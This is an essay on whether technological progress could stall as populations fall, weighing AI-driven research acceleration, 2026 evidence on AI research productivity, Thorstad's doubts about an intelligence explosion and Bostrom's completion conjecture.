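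If research effort grew by 40% a year instead of 4%, long-run technological growth would rise from 1.25% to 12.5% a year. Compressing a century of progress into a decade would require faster growth than that, about 600-fold over the ten years, because researchers would have to make up for duplicated work and harder ideas. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches human effort. That is about a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace.

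AI could prevent the ending that Jones describes with much less growth than this, just by keeping total research effort from shrinking. In the table, technology has no upper limit when the number of researchers is constant, so a fixed number of AI researchers, repaired and replaced as necessary, would be enough to keep technology advancing slowly.

They would still need chips, electricity and laboratories, which people currently build and maintain. In a future described in a Free Press essay, countries have a fraction of their present populations and billions of AI agents, but still need people for many physical jobs. Such a country could have plenty of researchers but too few technicians to run their experiments. Robots would have to do much of this work before AI could fully replace a disappearing population.

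The need for experiments would also limit the speed of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to help most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can do much through reasoning and simulation, and less in drug development, where human trials take years. It still forecasts a century's progress in a decade, because overall progress depends on the average across fields.

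### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining has improved about seven times faster since early 2026. They used data on 13 models that Pachocki (2026) reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had measured how well each model predicted samples of the company's code that were held out of training.

If AI systems doing research caused the acceleration, it would be strong evidence that machines can replace human inventors. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the acceleration came mainly from human research and delayed spending, and might not last. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks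 any other explanation should have to do better.

The pretraining measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The measure could therefore miss some of the progress that matters most for research.

There is more direct evidence that AI speeds up researchers. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. That estimate is well below the eightfold increase in code, which suggests that writing code was only one of the things holding researchers back.

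AI can now also find important ideas that generations of human researchers missed, at least in mathematics. An OpenAI model, which gw thinks was GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related model, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

AI has done less well at inventing new ways to build AI. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on AI research without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients similar to those in published work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic likewise said in June that Claude could do the incremental work between major changes of approach.

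Incremental work may be enough to keep technology from stalling, but it would eventually run short without new approaches. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI ability, so AI's contribution to research could keep growing for a while even if the supply of chips did not.

### Why an explosion might not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will speed up its own progress for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, the number of new American drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers might work faster, but in his view they would also find new ideas harder and harder to find, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

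He also expects bottlenecks. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some limits are physical. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for long.

More computing power also doesn't bring a proportional gain in ability. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration that found exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

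Fast growth at one moment is weak evidence about the distant future. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted it would be infinite by 2026. The same caution applies to the acceleration in OpenAI's data, which covers less than a year.

These are good reasons to doubt that explosive growth would last through many generations of AI, but they do not imply that technology would stop advancing. Thorstad himself calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That growth would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion, but a thousandfold increase would still be enormous progress.

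### When nothing important remains to invent

Growth cannot continue at the same rate forever. At 1% a year, the level of technology would multiply about 10^43-fold in 10,000 years, and there is no reason to expect physics to allow that. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is true and development does not stop early, it will end at technological maturity.

Competition would help bring this ending about, because each power would keep looking for an advantage until none remained. Rivals might then go on fighting over land and energy with technology that had stopped changing. A defender of the catastrophe claim could fairly call this the completion of technological development rather than its failure, but development would still have ended without a catastrophe.

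Some people think technology will stop advancing much earlier because its later stages are too complex. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because the safeguards add complexity and new ways to fail. Bostrom gives the example of a site that hires more guards and so increases the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software development faces a similar barrier.

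Bostrom replies that if people can divide a problem into steps they know how to take, its difficulty only causes delay. A permanent barrier would require something worse, such as enormously complex machines that fail if any part is wrong and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Such barriers would also have to block every technology able to transform human life, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, which Bostrom thinks is unlikely.

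Bostrom's conclusion depends partly on whether the barriers have separate causes. If each of three routes had an independent 50% chance of being blocked, the chance that all three would be blocked is 12.5%. If the routes instead shared one weakness, such as people's inability to manage very large organisations, which blocked either all of them or none, the chance would be 50%. Bostrom considers this kind of social limit, but doubts that the necessary technologies would require a much more complex society than today's.

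His argument also assumes that people have enough time and keep working. In Jones's Empty Planet scenario, time is unlimited, but a shrinking population would do only a finite amount of further research, so it might never finish a long series of steps even if every step were possible. Falling population is a more serious threat to technological maturity than complexity, because it could stop people from taking steps that are well within their abilities.

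### The endings that AI makes less likely

AI has made it much less likely that a falling population will halt technological development. Hanson thought that people would struggle to achieve human-level AI before the decline, but progress in 2026 suggests they have decades to spare. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is still a good reason to expect growth to slow, especially if the supply of chips stops growing, but it would not end development as long as research effort held up. AI has also made completion more likely, because it could do the research that a shrinking population would leave undone and bring technological maturity much closer.

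These changes depend on people continuing to develop and use AI. If rivals agreed to ban advanced AI permanently, they might lose the only means of replacing human researchers as the population shrinks. If fertility then stayed below replacement, other technologies would also advance more slowly, and progress could stop altogether, even though the rivals had meant to give up only one technology. A ban that let people keep using existing AI for research would carry less of this risk.
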